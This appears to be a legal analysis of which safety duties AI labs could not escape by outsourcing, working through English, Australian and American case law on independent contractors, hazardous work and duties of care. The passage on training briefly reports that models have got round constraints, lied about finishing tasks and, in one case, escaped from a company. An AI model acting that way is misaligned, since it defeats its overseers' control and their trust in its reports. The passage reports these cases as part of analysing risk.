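# Which AI Safety Responsibilities Labs Should Be Unable to Outsource

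## What changes, and what does not, when a lab hires a contractor

Labs, the companies that train general-purpose AI models and decide whether to release them, pay other firms to label data and test models, and rely on still others to bring the finished product to customers. Many of these firms are independent contractors, which agree to produce a result and control how they do the work. In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Australia, a business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable if the contractor's carelessness hurts someone. The exception is a non-delegable duty, which is a duty to see that whoever does the work takes care. A company that owes one remains liable if its contractor is careless. Judges developed the idea in disputes about party walls, coal mines, hospitals and schools, and this report asks which of a lab's safety tasks it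 should cover.

One of the school cases, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned Annie Woodland, who was ten when she got into difficulties during a swimming lesson in July 2000 and was left with a serious brain injury. Her school provided the lesson in school hours, but Essex County Council, the education authority responsible for the school, employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard. It had a contract for lessons with Direct Swimming Services, which had engaged them both. The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the council could still be held responsible for them.

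A lot of money depended on it. According to the trial judgment, *Woodland v Maxwell & Anor* (High Court of Justice, 2015), the teacher had no insurance for the lesson, and Annie's lawyers never sued her. Late in 2014 Stopford's insurer decided that her policy did not cover her as a provider of swimming teachers, so the lifeguard was the only one of the three with an insurer that would pay.

### The ordinary rule

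English law started with a rule that supported the council: someone who employs a contractor is not liable for the negligence of the contractor or the contractor's staff. Lord Blackburn, in the House of Lords in 1881, traced the rule to a case of 1840. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment for the UK Supreme Court in Annie's case, explained that negligence makes people liable for what they themselves do carelessly, and ordinarily not for what others do or fail to do. American lawyers tend to put more weight on control. *Clarifying the Peculiar Risk Doctrine* (Welsh 1988), a study of California law, gives the usual rationale that a hirer with no right to control how the contractor works should not pay for the contractor's mistakes.

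Courts still apply the rule. In the New York Appellate Division's *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), a dealer had hired a haulage firm to deliver a prefabricated shed 14 feet wide, and on the way the shed struck and severely injured a construction worker. Four of the five judges held that the dealer was not liable, because the haulier was an independent contractor and the job was not dangerous enough for an exception to apply.

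The strength of the rule varies by jurisdiction. Minnesota's highest court said in 1937 that it was "now primarily important as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions", and Welsh counted 24 exceptions in the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1965. In England, Lord Sumption wanted to keep "the exception from eating up the rule", although he allowed an exception in Annie's case.

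### Four claims, and what each requires

After an accident like Annie's the law offers up to four different claims. They differ mainly in whose carelessness the claimant has to prove.

The simplest claim is against the contractor. Hiring arrangements further up the chain never excuse the person who was careless. The claimant has to prove negligence, which *Alonzo v. Menholt*, a Minnesota Supreme Court decision from July 2024, breaks into four elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, an injury, and a sufficiently close causal link between the breach and the injury. At Annie's trial, the judge found that both the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. Annie had been in the water for at least 50 seconds and in trouble for at least 30. The teacher was a few feet away, and the lifeguard, though on the other side of the pool, had been trained to scan her whole area every ten seconds. Somebody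 hurt by an AI model would find it much harder to prove negligence by, say, a data-labelling firm, because she would have to trace her injury back through the model to particular careless labels.

If the careless person is an employee, the claimant can sue the employer under vicarious liability. She must show that the employee wronged her while acting within the scope of his employment, but she need not show that the employer did anything wrong. By 2013 English courts had extended this liability to relationships "sufficiently analogous to employment", such as that between a religious order and its brothers, but, as the UK Supreme Court noted, never to truly independent contractors. A lab is therefore automatically liable for the negligence of a safety tester on its payroll. If it moves the same task to an outside firm, that automatic liability disappears, even though the task and the risk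 to the public may be unchanged.

The hirer can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor. *Alonzo* arose from a sugar-beet harvest. One Minnesota farm, Menholt Farms, had hired another to haul its beets around the clock, and the second farm's driver, who had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired, crossed the centre line and hit another truck. Menholt Farms had never asked how its contractor screened drivers. The court held that Minnesota law allows a claim for negligent selection of a contractor, as most American states do, and insisted that this is no exception to the ordinary rule, since the hirer pays for its own fault. (On whether Menholt Farms had in fact been careless the judges split evenly, so the farm's victory in the courts below stood.)

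A claimant alleging negligent selection must prove that the hirer failed to take reasonable care in choosing the contractor, and that the harm came from the very quality that made the choice careless. The more dangerous and skilled the work, the more care the hirer must take. Someone hiring for an ordinary, low-risk job may rely on a contractor's good reputation, while someone hiring for highly dangerous specialist work may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. A lab that pays outsiders to probe a model for dangerous abilities would presumably be held to the higher standard. The second requirement limits which harms the hirer is liable for. A hirer who carelessly picks an attentive but unskilled contractor is liable for harm caused by the lack of skill, but not for harm caused by a moment's inattention. Once a lab has made proper inquiries and chosen a competent firm, a claim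 for negligent selection fails, however badly the firm does the job.

A non-delegable duty fills that gap. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), requires the claimant to prove that the defendant hired the third party for a job involving the duty, that the third party's conduct breached it, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The claimant does not have to prove any fault in the hirer's own conduct. Whether the duty exists is a question of law for the judge, and most of the argument is about that. In England the claimant must show that she falls within a recognised category, and Annie did so as a vulnerable child in the school's care.

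The Supreme Court decided only that the council could owe such a duty, and the family still had to prove negligence at a trial. They did so in February 2015, which made the council liable. Two months later, in the High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Ors* (2015), a ruling on who should pay how much, the same judge said that the council was in breach although "it had no role in the provision of the swimming lessons". The council had asked the lifeguard to repay everything, or failing that half. The judge thought the teacher was mainly to blame and ordered the lifeguard to repay a third. He saw no reason why the council could not also have claimed against the teacher if she had been insured or had substantial assets. She was not a party and had no insurance, so the council had to pay the rest.

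Lady Hale, who agreed with Lord Sumption, tested the result on three imaginary ten-year-olds, all hurt through carelessness in school swimming lessons. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, so she can rely on a contract. Belinda's state school uses swimming teachers employed by the education authority, which is vicariously liable for them. Clara's state school buys its lessons from an outside firm, and without a non-delegable duty she could not recover from the school. Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person would see the sense in treating the girls differently. The argument applies only partly to labs. It shows why an organisation's staffing choices should not decide whether an injured person is compensated, but it relies on the schools having undertaken to look after the girls, and most people whom an AI model might harm have no such relationship with its developer.

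### Handing over the work and keeping the duty

A company can hire someone else to do the work that a "non-delegable" duty requires, despite the name. Lord Sumption observed that the work "may well be delegable, and usually is". In a 1938 House of Lords case about a mine owner's duty to provide a safe system of work, Lord Macmillan said that an owner without the technical qualifications must perform the duty through somebody who has them, and remains responsible if that person fails, however competent he seemed. Similarly, a lab might be right to send a difficult evaluation to outside specialists, and even negligent not to, but still be liable for their mistakes if it owed a non-delegable duty to have the model tested. Lord Blackburn said in 1881 that a hirer may bargain for an indemnity, a promise by the contractor to repay what the hirer has to pay out, but that this does not reduce what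 the hirer owes the victim.

Even under a non-delegable duty, the hirer is normally liable only if someone was careless. If the judge had found that the teacher and the lifeguard both kept a proper watch, Annie would have lost against the council too. California's Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1968, in cases about cars whose brakes failed. It held that brake failure alone does not make an owner liable, but that to escape liability he must show both that he acted reasonably and that the failure was not due to the negligence of anyone he employed to inspect or repair the brakes, including contractors. In those cases, the burden of proof moved to the defendant. If courts ever took the same approach to AI labs, it would considerably help claimants who cannot see inside a lab's supply chain.

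Lawyers disagree about what kind of liability this is. In England, the hirer is liable for breaching its own duty, which the UK Supreme Court has distinguished from vicarious liability. California's judges, explaining their instruction, quote authorities that call it a form of vicarious liability. The Australian Treasury's *Non-Delegable Duties and Vicarious Liability* (2019), a chapter from a government review, describes the concept as "in effect, a technique for creating" exceptions to the contractor rule. Morgan, in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, finds the English reasoning unconvincing and sees a case for openly recognising vicarious liability for contractors, now that businesses and public bodies outsource so much.

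Whether a lab's liability is classed as vicarious or personal can matter in practice. Vicarious liability requires that someone else wronged the claimant, but breach of a personal duty may not. Lord Browne-Wilkinson suggested in 1995, in remarks that were not part of the decision, that a hospital could be in breach through the acts of staff who owed the patient no duty themselves. A data labeler on another continent quite possibly owes no duty to a stranger whom the model later harms. On the English view, a lab that owed the stranger a non-delegable duty could still be liable. The American position is less clear, because California's jury instruction covers only whether the contractor's conduct breached the hirer's duty.

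### Carelessness on the side

Even a hirer with a non-delegable duty is not liable for everything a contractor does on the job. The contractor alone is liable for collateral negligence, meaning carelessness in something incidental to the function handed over. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption held that the negligence must be in "the very function" that the council had taken on and passed to its contractor, and watching children in the water plainly met that requirement.

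Other cases are harder to sort. In *Schmidlin*, decided by California's Supreme Court in 1915, painters working on a large sign left a bucket of paint unsecured on a platform, and it fell on someone below as the platform went up the side of the building. The court treated this as collateral to the painting, so the building's owner was not liable. Welsh thinks the owner would be liable under modern law, and points out that the second *Restatement* uses the same facts to illustrate a risk for which the hirer is liable. The two results differ only in whether the job is described as painting a sign or as painting a sign above people's heads.

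The same difficulty would arise with AI contractors. Suppose a lab owed a non-delegable duty to test a model for help with making weapons, and hired a firm to do it. Skipping half the tests would be negligence in the function itself, while running over a cyclist on the way to the lab would be collateral negligence. If a tester lost a laptop containing the model's dangerous answers, the lab's liability would depend on whether keeping those answers safe was part of testing. It probably was, but the lab's lawyers could argue otherwise, and a contract that spelled out the security measures would make that harder.

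### The American restatement of 2025

The American Law Institute, an independent organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, is restating American law on these points. Its Restatements are not binding, but courts often follow them. In May 2025 its members approved the "Miscellaneous Provisions" volume of the third series on torts, according to the institute's *Torts* (2025). Tentative Draft No. 4 of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* devotes four sections to nondelegable duties. Section 7 covers the effect of such a duty, section 8 defines an independent contractor, section 9 covers duties involving physical harm, and section 10 covers duties that do not involve physical harm.

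All four are in the part on vicarious liability, which puts the Institute closer to California's view than to England's. The separate section for non-physical harm is somewhat relevant to AI, because a contractor's carelessness with a lab's data is more likely to expose private information or cost people money than to injure them. Lawyers may cite the approved draft as the Institute's position until the official text appears.

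### What labs hand to outsiders

Labs give others roughly four kinds of work. Outside workers label, rate and clean the data that shapes a model's behaviour. Specialist firms do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully) and evaluation (structured tests of what it can do and how well its safeguards work). Some contractors need sensitive access, such as to unreleased models or users' data. Deployers are businesses that offer a model to the public in their own products and services. The contractor rule fits deployers least well, because they are often customers buying access to the lab's model rather than contractors the lab has hired.

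In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, an essay on American law, Choi (2024) says AI companies might classify the people who compile and clean large datasets as independent contractors and so disclaim responsibility for them. Choi calls this "liability arbitrage" and thinks the common practice of reusing code could make it appealing to outsource as much AI work as possible. The essay does not report that any lab has done this.

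In California, a manufacturer that leaves final assembly or inspection to a later seller may be vicariously liable for defects introduced at that stage, according to a 2022 case about Yamaha quoted in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's instruction. One reason the court gave was that the injured person should not have to work out which company in the chain was careless. Outside testing of a model is a little like inspection, but a testing firm is not a seller, and Choi notes lingering questions about whether AI counts as a "product" at all.

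*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the nearest guidance in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers, published it in 2026 after a consultation early that year. It sets out what its drafters take the law to be, and it does not bind the courts. The drafters had little else to go on, and a note on the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, *AI liability*, has the words "no caselaw" in its title. The final version added a discussion of non-delegable duties. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary, a National Health Service trust that uses a defective AI diagnostic tool cannot escape liability to its patient by blaming the developer, though it may seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. In that example the trust owes the non-delegable duty, and the AI developer is in the same position as the swimming teacher.

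## When the work is dangerous: liability for a contractor's hazards

Annie Woodland could sue her education authority because she was in its care. A stranger injured by an AI model would need a different reason to hold a lab liable for its contractors, and the oldest is that the contractors' work was dangerous. Since the nineteenth century, English judges have held some landowners liable for contractors whose work endangered neighbours, and American courts later developed rules for hazardous work in general.

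### From a reservoir to a photographer's flash

In *Rylands v Fletcher* a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but Mr Justice Blackburn held him liable in 1866, and the House of Lords agreed two years later. The UK Supreme Court observed in *Woodland* that the mill owner's duty to keep the water in must have been non-delegable, since the contractors had caused the escape, although Blackburn did not say so explicitly.

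In *Dalton v Angus* (1881), a contractor working on one piece of land had removed the support for the land next door. Lord Blackburn thought it irrelevant that the landowner had not done the work himself. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), he applied the same principle to a duty of care. A householder was rebuilding his house when his builder carelessly cut into the party wall, and parts of both houses collapsed. Lord Blackburn thought the householder had to see that reasonable skill and care went into the work, and that hiring a builder did not relieve him of this duty, though he did not have to guarantee that the neighbour's wall would survive.

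Lawyers can read these decisions as being about dangerous work or about neighbours. The Court of Appeal took the first view in *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934). A firm had hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to the curtains. The court held the firm liable to the cinema's owners because the operation was "extra-hazardous". On that reading, anyone hurt by sufficiently dangerous work can sue whoever commissioned it.

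Lord Sumption preferred to explain the duty by the existing relationship between owners of adjoining land rather than by the hazard. He thought many of the hazard cases rested on "arbitrary distinctions" between ordinary and extraordinary dangers, and that they might be "ripe for re-examination". He left them standing because the case before him concerned a swimming lesson, which was not extra-hazardous, so the court did not need to decide. In 2008, in a case about a fire at a waste plant, the Court of Appeal had already limited *Honeywill* to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. An English claimant hurt by a lab's careless contractor could still rely on the rule, but judges dislike it and would probably look for reasons to apply it narrowly.

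### The American tests

American courts mostly start from the second *Restatement of Torts*. Section 416 covers work that the hirer should recognise as likely to create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm unless someone takes special precautions. Section 427 covers work involving a special danger that the hirer knows, or has reason to know, is "inherent in or normal to the work". The two sections overlap heavily, and both require the claimant to show that the contractor failed to take reasonable precautions against the special danger. The hirer is then liable, even if it chose the contractor carefully.

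The official commentary on section 416 gives an example from road haulage. A business that hires a contractor to carry its goods is not liable if the contractor speeds or neglects his brakes, because those are ordinary risks of driving that ordinary care deals with. But if the cargo is giant logs weighing several tons, the business is liable when the contractor fails to anchor them properly.

Section 427A is stricter. It makes someone who hires a contractor for an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, liable to the same extent as the contractor, even if no one was careless. Section 58 of the third *Restatement* now states this rule. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Section 59 deals separately with peculiar risks.

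A lorry-load of logs is reasonably safe once the crew has anchored it, and the hirer pays because the crew failed to do so. Blasting, however, can throw rock through a neighbour's roof even if the crew does everything right.

### A shed on a New York road

The outcome of *Deitrich*, the case of the 14-foot-wide shed, depended on which kind of danger the claimant had to show. The shed was so large that moving it required a special permit. In October 2021 the haulier's driver was taking it through roadworks in the village of Malone when its side struck Anthony Deitrich, who was working there. A trial judge allowed the claim against the dealer to continue, reasoning that moving an oversized load was inherently dangerous. On 5 February 2026 the New York Appellate Division reversed that decision and dismissed the claim.

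The majority focused on the allegations that the driver had failed to watch one side of his vehicle and had crossed into the next lane. The driver of "the smallest sedan" could do the same, so the majority saw this as ordinary carelessness unrelated to the size of the load. The permit did not change that conclusion, because the rules on oversized loads set a basic standard of care and leave the operator to comply with it. The driver had agreed in his testimony that the job was dangerous if done badly, but the majority pointed out that this is true of any job. On this reasoning, someone suing a lab could not prove that a contractor's work was inherently dangerous just by showing that regulators supervise it or that experts worry about what happens when it goes wrong.

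The majority's legal test is harder to accept. Justice Powers quoted section 427 and then section 58, as if section 58 were a newer wording of the same rule, and found no inherent danger because there was no significant risk "if reasonable care were exercised". But significant risk despite reasonable care is a condition for abnormally dangerous activities. If courts applied it to the giant logs, the hirer would not be liable, since well-anchored logs are not a significant risk either. It would also make the exception almost useless when contractors are careless, which is usually how a manageable risk becomes an accident. The majority had some support, because New York's highest court had used similar language about school buses in 1995. Deitrich might also have lost under section 427, because his lawyers had complained mainly about bad driving.

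Justice Fisher dissented and would have let a jury decide. Fisher noted that under New York law, washing a rubber mat on a pavement may be inherently dangerous while carrying gravel over hilly, unpaved roads may not be, because the circumstances matter more than the object. The shed was wider than its trailer, and its warning flags were clipped on, although the regulations called for flags on staffs. Fisher thought this was much like failing to anchor the logs. The majority answered that the trailer had been custom-built for sheds and that nobody had claimed it was inadequate.

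Fisher also criticized the dealer's policy of "always" hiring others to move buildings larger than eight feet by six, rather than dealing with the permits and licences itself. A lab that sent its most hazardous tests to outside firms to avoid handling the results would be open to the same criticism.

Other courts have found some loads inherently dangerous. The New York majority mentioned a 2005 Florida decision about moving an 82-ton turbine as a contrast.

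### The danger has to cause the harm

A hirer whose business is plainly dangerous is liable on that ground only for injuries that the danger causes. The Oklahoma Supreme Court applied this limit in *Bouziden v. Alfalfa Electric Cooperative, Inc.* (2000). The cooperative had hired a contractor, O & M, to replace utility poles on a branch line. On 22 February 1996, a fire started under O & M's digger truck after it had crossed rough country. The crew could not drive the truck out because they had placed the new poles in front of it. Firefighters had nearly contained the fire when the wind rose and spread it across some 80,000 acres of Oklahoma and Kansas. About 150 families lost property. O & M's insurer paid its policy limit into court, and the families continued their claim against the cooperative.

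The court accepted that transmitting electricity is inherently dangerous, and that a power company cannot delegate its duty to guard against those dangers. But this line had carried no current for about two years, and nobody disputed that the wires had played no part in the fire. Any carelessness with the truck was therefore collateral negligence, and the court held that the cooperative owed the families no non-delegable duty. (It still sent the case back, because the trial judge should not have let the jury consider whether some later event, such as the wind, had broken the chain of causation.) If O & M's carelessness had caused a live wire to start the same fire, the cooperative would presumably have been liable.

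The judges compared the case with an earlier one about a flood in the 1920s. A railway had let Oklahoma City raise the railway's embankment across the North Canadian River, which left only one opening for the water. After heavy rain, the river backed up and flooded the property of a landowner named Boyd. In 1929 the court held that the railway owed a non-delegable duty not to obstruct the river, even though the city had carried out the change. Boyd's loss came directly from the danger of blocking a river, whereas the families' loss had nothing to do with electricity.

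### Whether danger is enough

Lord Sumption had a more basic objection to these rules, which was that whether a duty is non-delegable "cannot depend simply on the degree of risk involved". Ordinary negligence law already requires more care when the risk is greater, including in the choice of a contractor. Once a lab has taken that care, the size of the risk does not by itself explain why the lab should also pay for the contractor's mistakes.

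The High Court of Australia had given a better explanation in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994). Contractors were welding on the port authority's premises, near cartons of flammable insulating foam, when a fire broke out and ruined goods that General Jones was storing next door. The judges absorbed *Rylands* into the law of negligence, a step that English courts have refused to take, and held that the authority owed a non-delegable duty. They relied on control and dependence. The authority controlled the premises and had allowed dangerous work there. General Jones had no say in that work and could not protect itself. Lord Sumption accepted that control of the surroundings is a fundamental feature of the hazard cases, although he did not think it necessary in cases like Annie's.

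The Australian reasoning fits a lab quite well while a model remains unreleased. The lab decides which contractors may use the model, on what computers and with what safeguards. People outside the lab do not know which tests are under way and cannot make them safer. A court would have to accept that controlling access to a model is like controlling a building. That would be a real extension of the law, particularly when the computers belong to a cloud company. The argument weakens once a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the lab can no longer supervise how the model is used.

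### Training, testing and releasing a model

American courts have barely begun to consider general-purpose foundation models. Ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to their developers, according to the law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Applying the hazard rules to a lab's contractors is therefore partly guesswork, and it is better to consider each activity separately. In a 1990 decision about a chemical shipment, an American appeals court called abnormal danger "a property not of substances, but of activities" (quoted in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson, 2024). By the same reasoning, testing a model could be abnormally dangerous even if training it was not.

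#### Training

Much of the work that contractors do for training, such as labelling photographs, does not put strangers in physical danger. The more serious risks come from labs running very capable models internally, mainly to speed up their own research. Ramakrishnan cites companies' reports that models have got round constraints and lied about finishing tasks, and mentions a first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a leading AI company and causing mischief outside.

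It is uncertain how much of this risk remains when developers take reasonable care. They cannot reliably predict how a new model will behave, but they can limit what it can access and monitor what it does. If those precautions worked well, the remaining risk of physical harm might be too small for section 58 to apply. The case for calling the activity abnormally dangerous would be much stronger if the precautions regularly failed even when developers used them carefully.

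Training the most capable models looks uncommon because only a handful of companies do it, but under the commentary to the third *Restatement*, an activity can be in common usage even if few carry it out. For example, one company may run all the wires in a town, but transmitting electricity is still in common usage because the wires reach nearly every home. Transmitting electricity can therefore be inherently dangerous, as in Oklahoma, without being abnormally dangerous. A lab could say that its chatbots reach nearly every home too. The comparison fits a released model better than an experimental one that nobody outside the lab can use.

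Only some training work carries this danger. A firm that runs an unreleased model with freedom to act on computer networks takes on a risk that ordinary software contractors do not, and that labelling firms usually do not.

#### Testing for dangerous abilities

Sections 416 and 427 fit this work best. The testers try to make the model help design a pathogen or break into a computer system, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The danger is a normal part of the job, and the lab knows about it because the danger is why it ordered the test.

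Reasonable care would probably remove most of the risk. Testers can isolate the computers, restrict who sees the answers and keep the model away from real targets. The work is uncommon, as section 58 requires, because only a few specialist firms do it. But section 58 also requires a highly significant risk that care cannot remove, so testing probably would not qualify. Sections 416 and 427 have no such requirement. They make the hirer liable when safety depends on special precautions that the contractor failed to take, as with the logs.

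A lab's liability for a careless tester could therefore depend on where the accident happened. In a state that keeps the legal tests separate, an injured person would have a good argument that the lab must pay. In New York, the lab could cite *Deitrich* and argue that a careful tester would have isolated the model, so the work was not inherently dangerous. The 2008 English decision would help a lab similarly. All these American sections also require physical harm to people or property. If a tester's mistake exposed private messages or emptied bank accounts, the victims would need another rule.

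#### Release

Reasonable care is less likely to remove the danger once the public has the model. Someone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and the lab cannot take the model back. Safeguards work better when users reach the model through the lab's own servers, but they are not perfect. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, as Ramakrishnan notes.

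American courts, however, have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous thing as an abnormally dangerous activity. The third *Restatement* gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from improper use rather than the sale. Releasing models is also becoming common. Whether the danger is special depends on what the model can do. A model that sends emails efficiently can help a criminal distribute malware, but that hardly makes its release a hazardous operation. The argument for treating release as hazardous is much stronger when a model can design new pathogens by itself. Even then, the lab normally decides whether to release the model, so the rule on contractors' hazards would matter only if the lab had handed over some part of the work, such as installing the safeguards.

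### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

Legal scholars have argued mostly about whether labs should be strictly liable for their own models, and much less about contractors. The answer also affects contracted work, because a lab that hired someone to carry on an abnormally dangerous activity would be liable under section 58 even if no one was proved careless.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most capable AI systems to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. People who do those things must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil mainly objects that negligence law addresses how carefully a lab trains or releases a model, not whether it should do so at all. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil adds that some failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases,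 a court could not name a precaution the lab should have taken.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, and there is good authority for that view. In a 1951 House of Lords case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A lab could be negligent in the same way for releasing a model whose behaviour it could not predict. Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent, and found none. When OpenAI answered the lawsuit from the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after its chatbot allegedly encouraged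 him, it said instead that it had tested the model thoroughly.

So negligence can cover the decision to go ahead, but it will not help someone injured by a release that was reasonable overall. Weil's argument still holds for those cases. If a model's benefits justify a small risk that no precaution could remove, and that risk injures somebody, the victim bears the loss under negligence and the lab bears it under strict liability. The cricket case does not settle which rule is fairer, because that depends on who should pay for other people's progress.

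Weil's other practical argument is that causation is hard to prove. Someone who proves that a lab skipped a safety test must normally also prove that the test would have prevented the injury, and the inner workings of AI models are hard to inspect. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the burden of proof in negligence cases where claimants had serious difficulty proving causation. Courts may do so again, but an injured person could not count on it.

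Henson relies on the older test in section 520 of the second *Restatement*, which has six factors: how high the risk is, how serious the harm would be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place is suitable, and whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. She argues that some AI tools could meet this test and that strict liability suits a technology whose makers do not fully understand what it does. She does not propose strict liability for every injury that AI causes.

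Her detailed example is a tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, not a frontier model. The tool predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were, so it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Its manufacturer and the researchers who had found the problem changed what the tool predicted, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as harm that reasonable care had not removed and estimates, very roughly, that it might affect almost four million Black patients. The calculation does not work, because 16% of a measure of bias is not 16% of the patients. And if one design change removed most of the problem, reasonable care was rather effective, which is normally a reason to use a negligence standard.

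Henson would also drop two of the six factors, common usage and the suitability of the place. That would make the test easier for AI to meet, but it would mean changing the law. Her point about unpredictability also faces a difficulty, because the third *Restatement* requires a foreseeable risk. A claimant could probably meet that requirement by showing that the lab foresaw the general kind of harm, even if not how the model would cause it.

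Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that labs do not collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay all the costs would discourage useful work. For example, a model might teach coding so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Another model might answer questions about safe doses of medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever a user misused an answer to harm himself, the developer might make the model refuse far too often. Weil proposes that governments subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not make any particular answer less risky for the company, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run. This argument is persuasive for widely used abilities like giving medical information, but less persuasive for the abilities that worry Weil most, since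 the public gains little from a model that will design a pathogen.

Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability could be limited to such abnormally dangerous abilities, but doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. The ability to carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid might qualify, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code, which defenders also need, might not. Legislatures have made such distinctions, though. California's frontier AI law, for instance, defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model that commits a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

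Ramakrishnan also objects that dangerous abilities will soon be common. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Such a spread might well defeat a claim under section 58, but an activity would not necessarily be common because several dozen labs did it. Many firms blast rock, and blasting is still the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. The rule protecting sellers also helps labs less than it first seems to, because a lab that trains a model or runs it internally is using it, not selling it. Ramakrishnan further objects that strict liability gives a company facing bankruptcy less reason to be careful and may discourage it from investigating risks.

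None of this is a strong objection to making labs answer for careless contractors under sections 416 and 427. The claimant would still have to prove that the contractor had failed to take reasonable precautions, so a lab would not have to pay for a justified release or a well-run test that ended badly. Under the negligence rule Ramakrishnan defends, a lab is automatically liable for the carelessness of its own testers but may not be liable for that of a reputable outside firm. Treating dangerous testing as work with a peculiar risk would remove that difference without making AI developers strictly liable. In New York, however, a claimant would first have to persuade a court to read *Deitrich* narrowly.

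## When the injured person was in the defendant's care: hospitals, schools and chatbots

Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty because they have taken charge of a person, even if the work is not especially dangerous. English and Australian judges developed this kind of duty mainly for hospital patients and schoolchildren. Teenagers now tell chatbots things they might once have told a doctor or a teacher, and it is unclear whether the companies behind the chatbots owe them a similar duty.

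### From an X-ray room to a swimming pool

Essex County Council had lost a related case in 1942, *Gold v Essex County Council*, over a careless radiographer at a hospital it ran. The radiographer was an employee, so the council was vicariously liable in the ordinary way. Lord Greene nevertheless suggested a broader principle, which the UK Supreme Court later adopted in *Woodland*. He thought a court should start with what the hospital had undertaken to do for the patient. If it had undertaken to provide treatment, it was liable for careless treatment whoever gave it, and it could not escape liability by arguing that a council cannot take an X-ray itself.

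Lord Justice Denning said much the same in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951). In his view, a hospital that chose and paid its doctors was liable for their negligence in treating patients, whether the doctors were employees or contractors. The other judges relied on ordinary vicarious liability, so his remarks did not bind later courts. Glanville Williams, an academic lawyer, complained in 1956 that judges were announcing such duties without explaining where they came from.

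The High Court of Australia gave more of an explanation in *Introvigne* (1982), where a child was injured at a school in the Australian Capital Territory. The federal government was responsible for the school but had arranged for the state of New South Wales to run it and employ the teachers. The court still held the federal government liable. Justice Mason thought that pupils' immaturity, inexperience and "propensity for mischief" justified a special responsibility for their safety.

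Two years later, in *Kondis*, a case about an employer's duty to a worker, he turned this into a general test. A defendant owes a non-delegable duty if it has taken on the "care, supervision or control" of another person or of that person's belongings, or if it is "so placed" in relation to them that it assumes a particular responsibility for their safety. In either case, the other person must have reason to expect that someone will take care. A chatbot user would probably rely on the words "so placed", which are looser than the words about care and control.

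### Lord Sumption's five features

Lord Sumption thought the Australian judges were broadly right, but in *Woodland* he set out the requirements in more detail. Leaving aside the cases about hazards and highways, he found five features shared by the successful claims.

The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection. Prisoners and residents of care homes are likely to qualify too. Lord Sumption reasoned that the law has long protected people who rely heavily on others who control much of their lives.

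The claimant also had a relationship with the defendant before the accident, which put the claimant in the defendant's "actual custody, charge or care". A court can infer from that relationship that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant. Courts can expect more of a school than of a stranger because the school has accepted the child and has authority over her.

The claimant had no control over how the defendant performed its duty, including whether it used its own staff or a contractor. Annie's parents did not choose Direct Swimming Services. Parents usually know nothing about a school's contractors, and only the school can check whether those contractors are competent.

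The defendant must have handed over a function integral to the duty it had taken on, together with the control over the claimant that went with it. This requirement stops a school from being liable for everybody its pupils meet. If teachers take a class to the zoo, they have not put the zookeeper in charge of the children, so the school is not liable if the zookeeper is careless. Lady Hale said the same of a careless ice-cream seller.

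Finally, the contractor was negligent in performing that function, not in something collateral to it. Without this requirement, the hirer would be insuring the claimant against anything the contractor might do.

Lord Sumption added that courts should impose such a duty on schools only so far as it is "fair, just and reasonable", because they should be careful about the cost to critical public services. Low (2015), in *Non-delegable Duty of Care*, asks whether this extra test is necessary when the five features are already so strict, and whether it applies only to public services. Low also suggests that *Woodland* may have narrowed the law, if duties that courts already recognised must now have all five features. Singapore's High Court applied the features in a case about an employee who drowned in the employer's swimming pool. It found most of the features missing and held that the employer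 could delegate the job of providing qualified lifeguards. So it matters a good deal that Annie was a child in a school lesson, and an adult who chats to an AI model for fun would find it much harder than a child to establish the duty.

### Providing a service and arranging one

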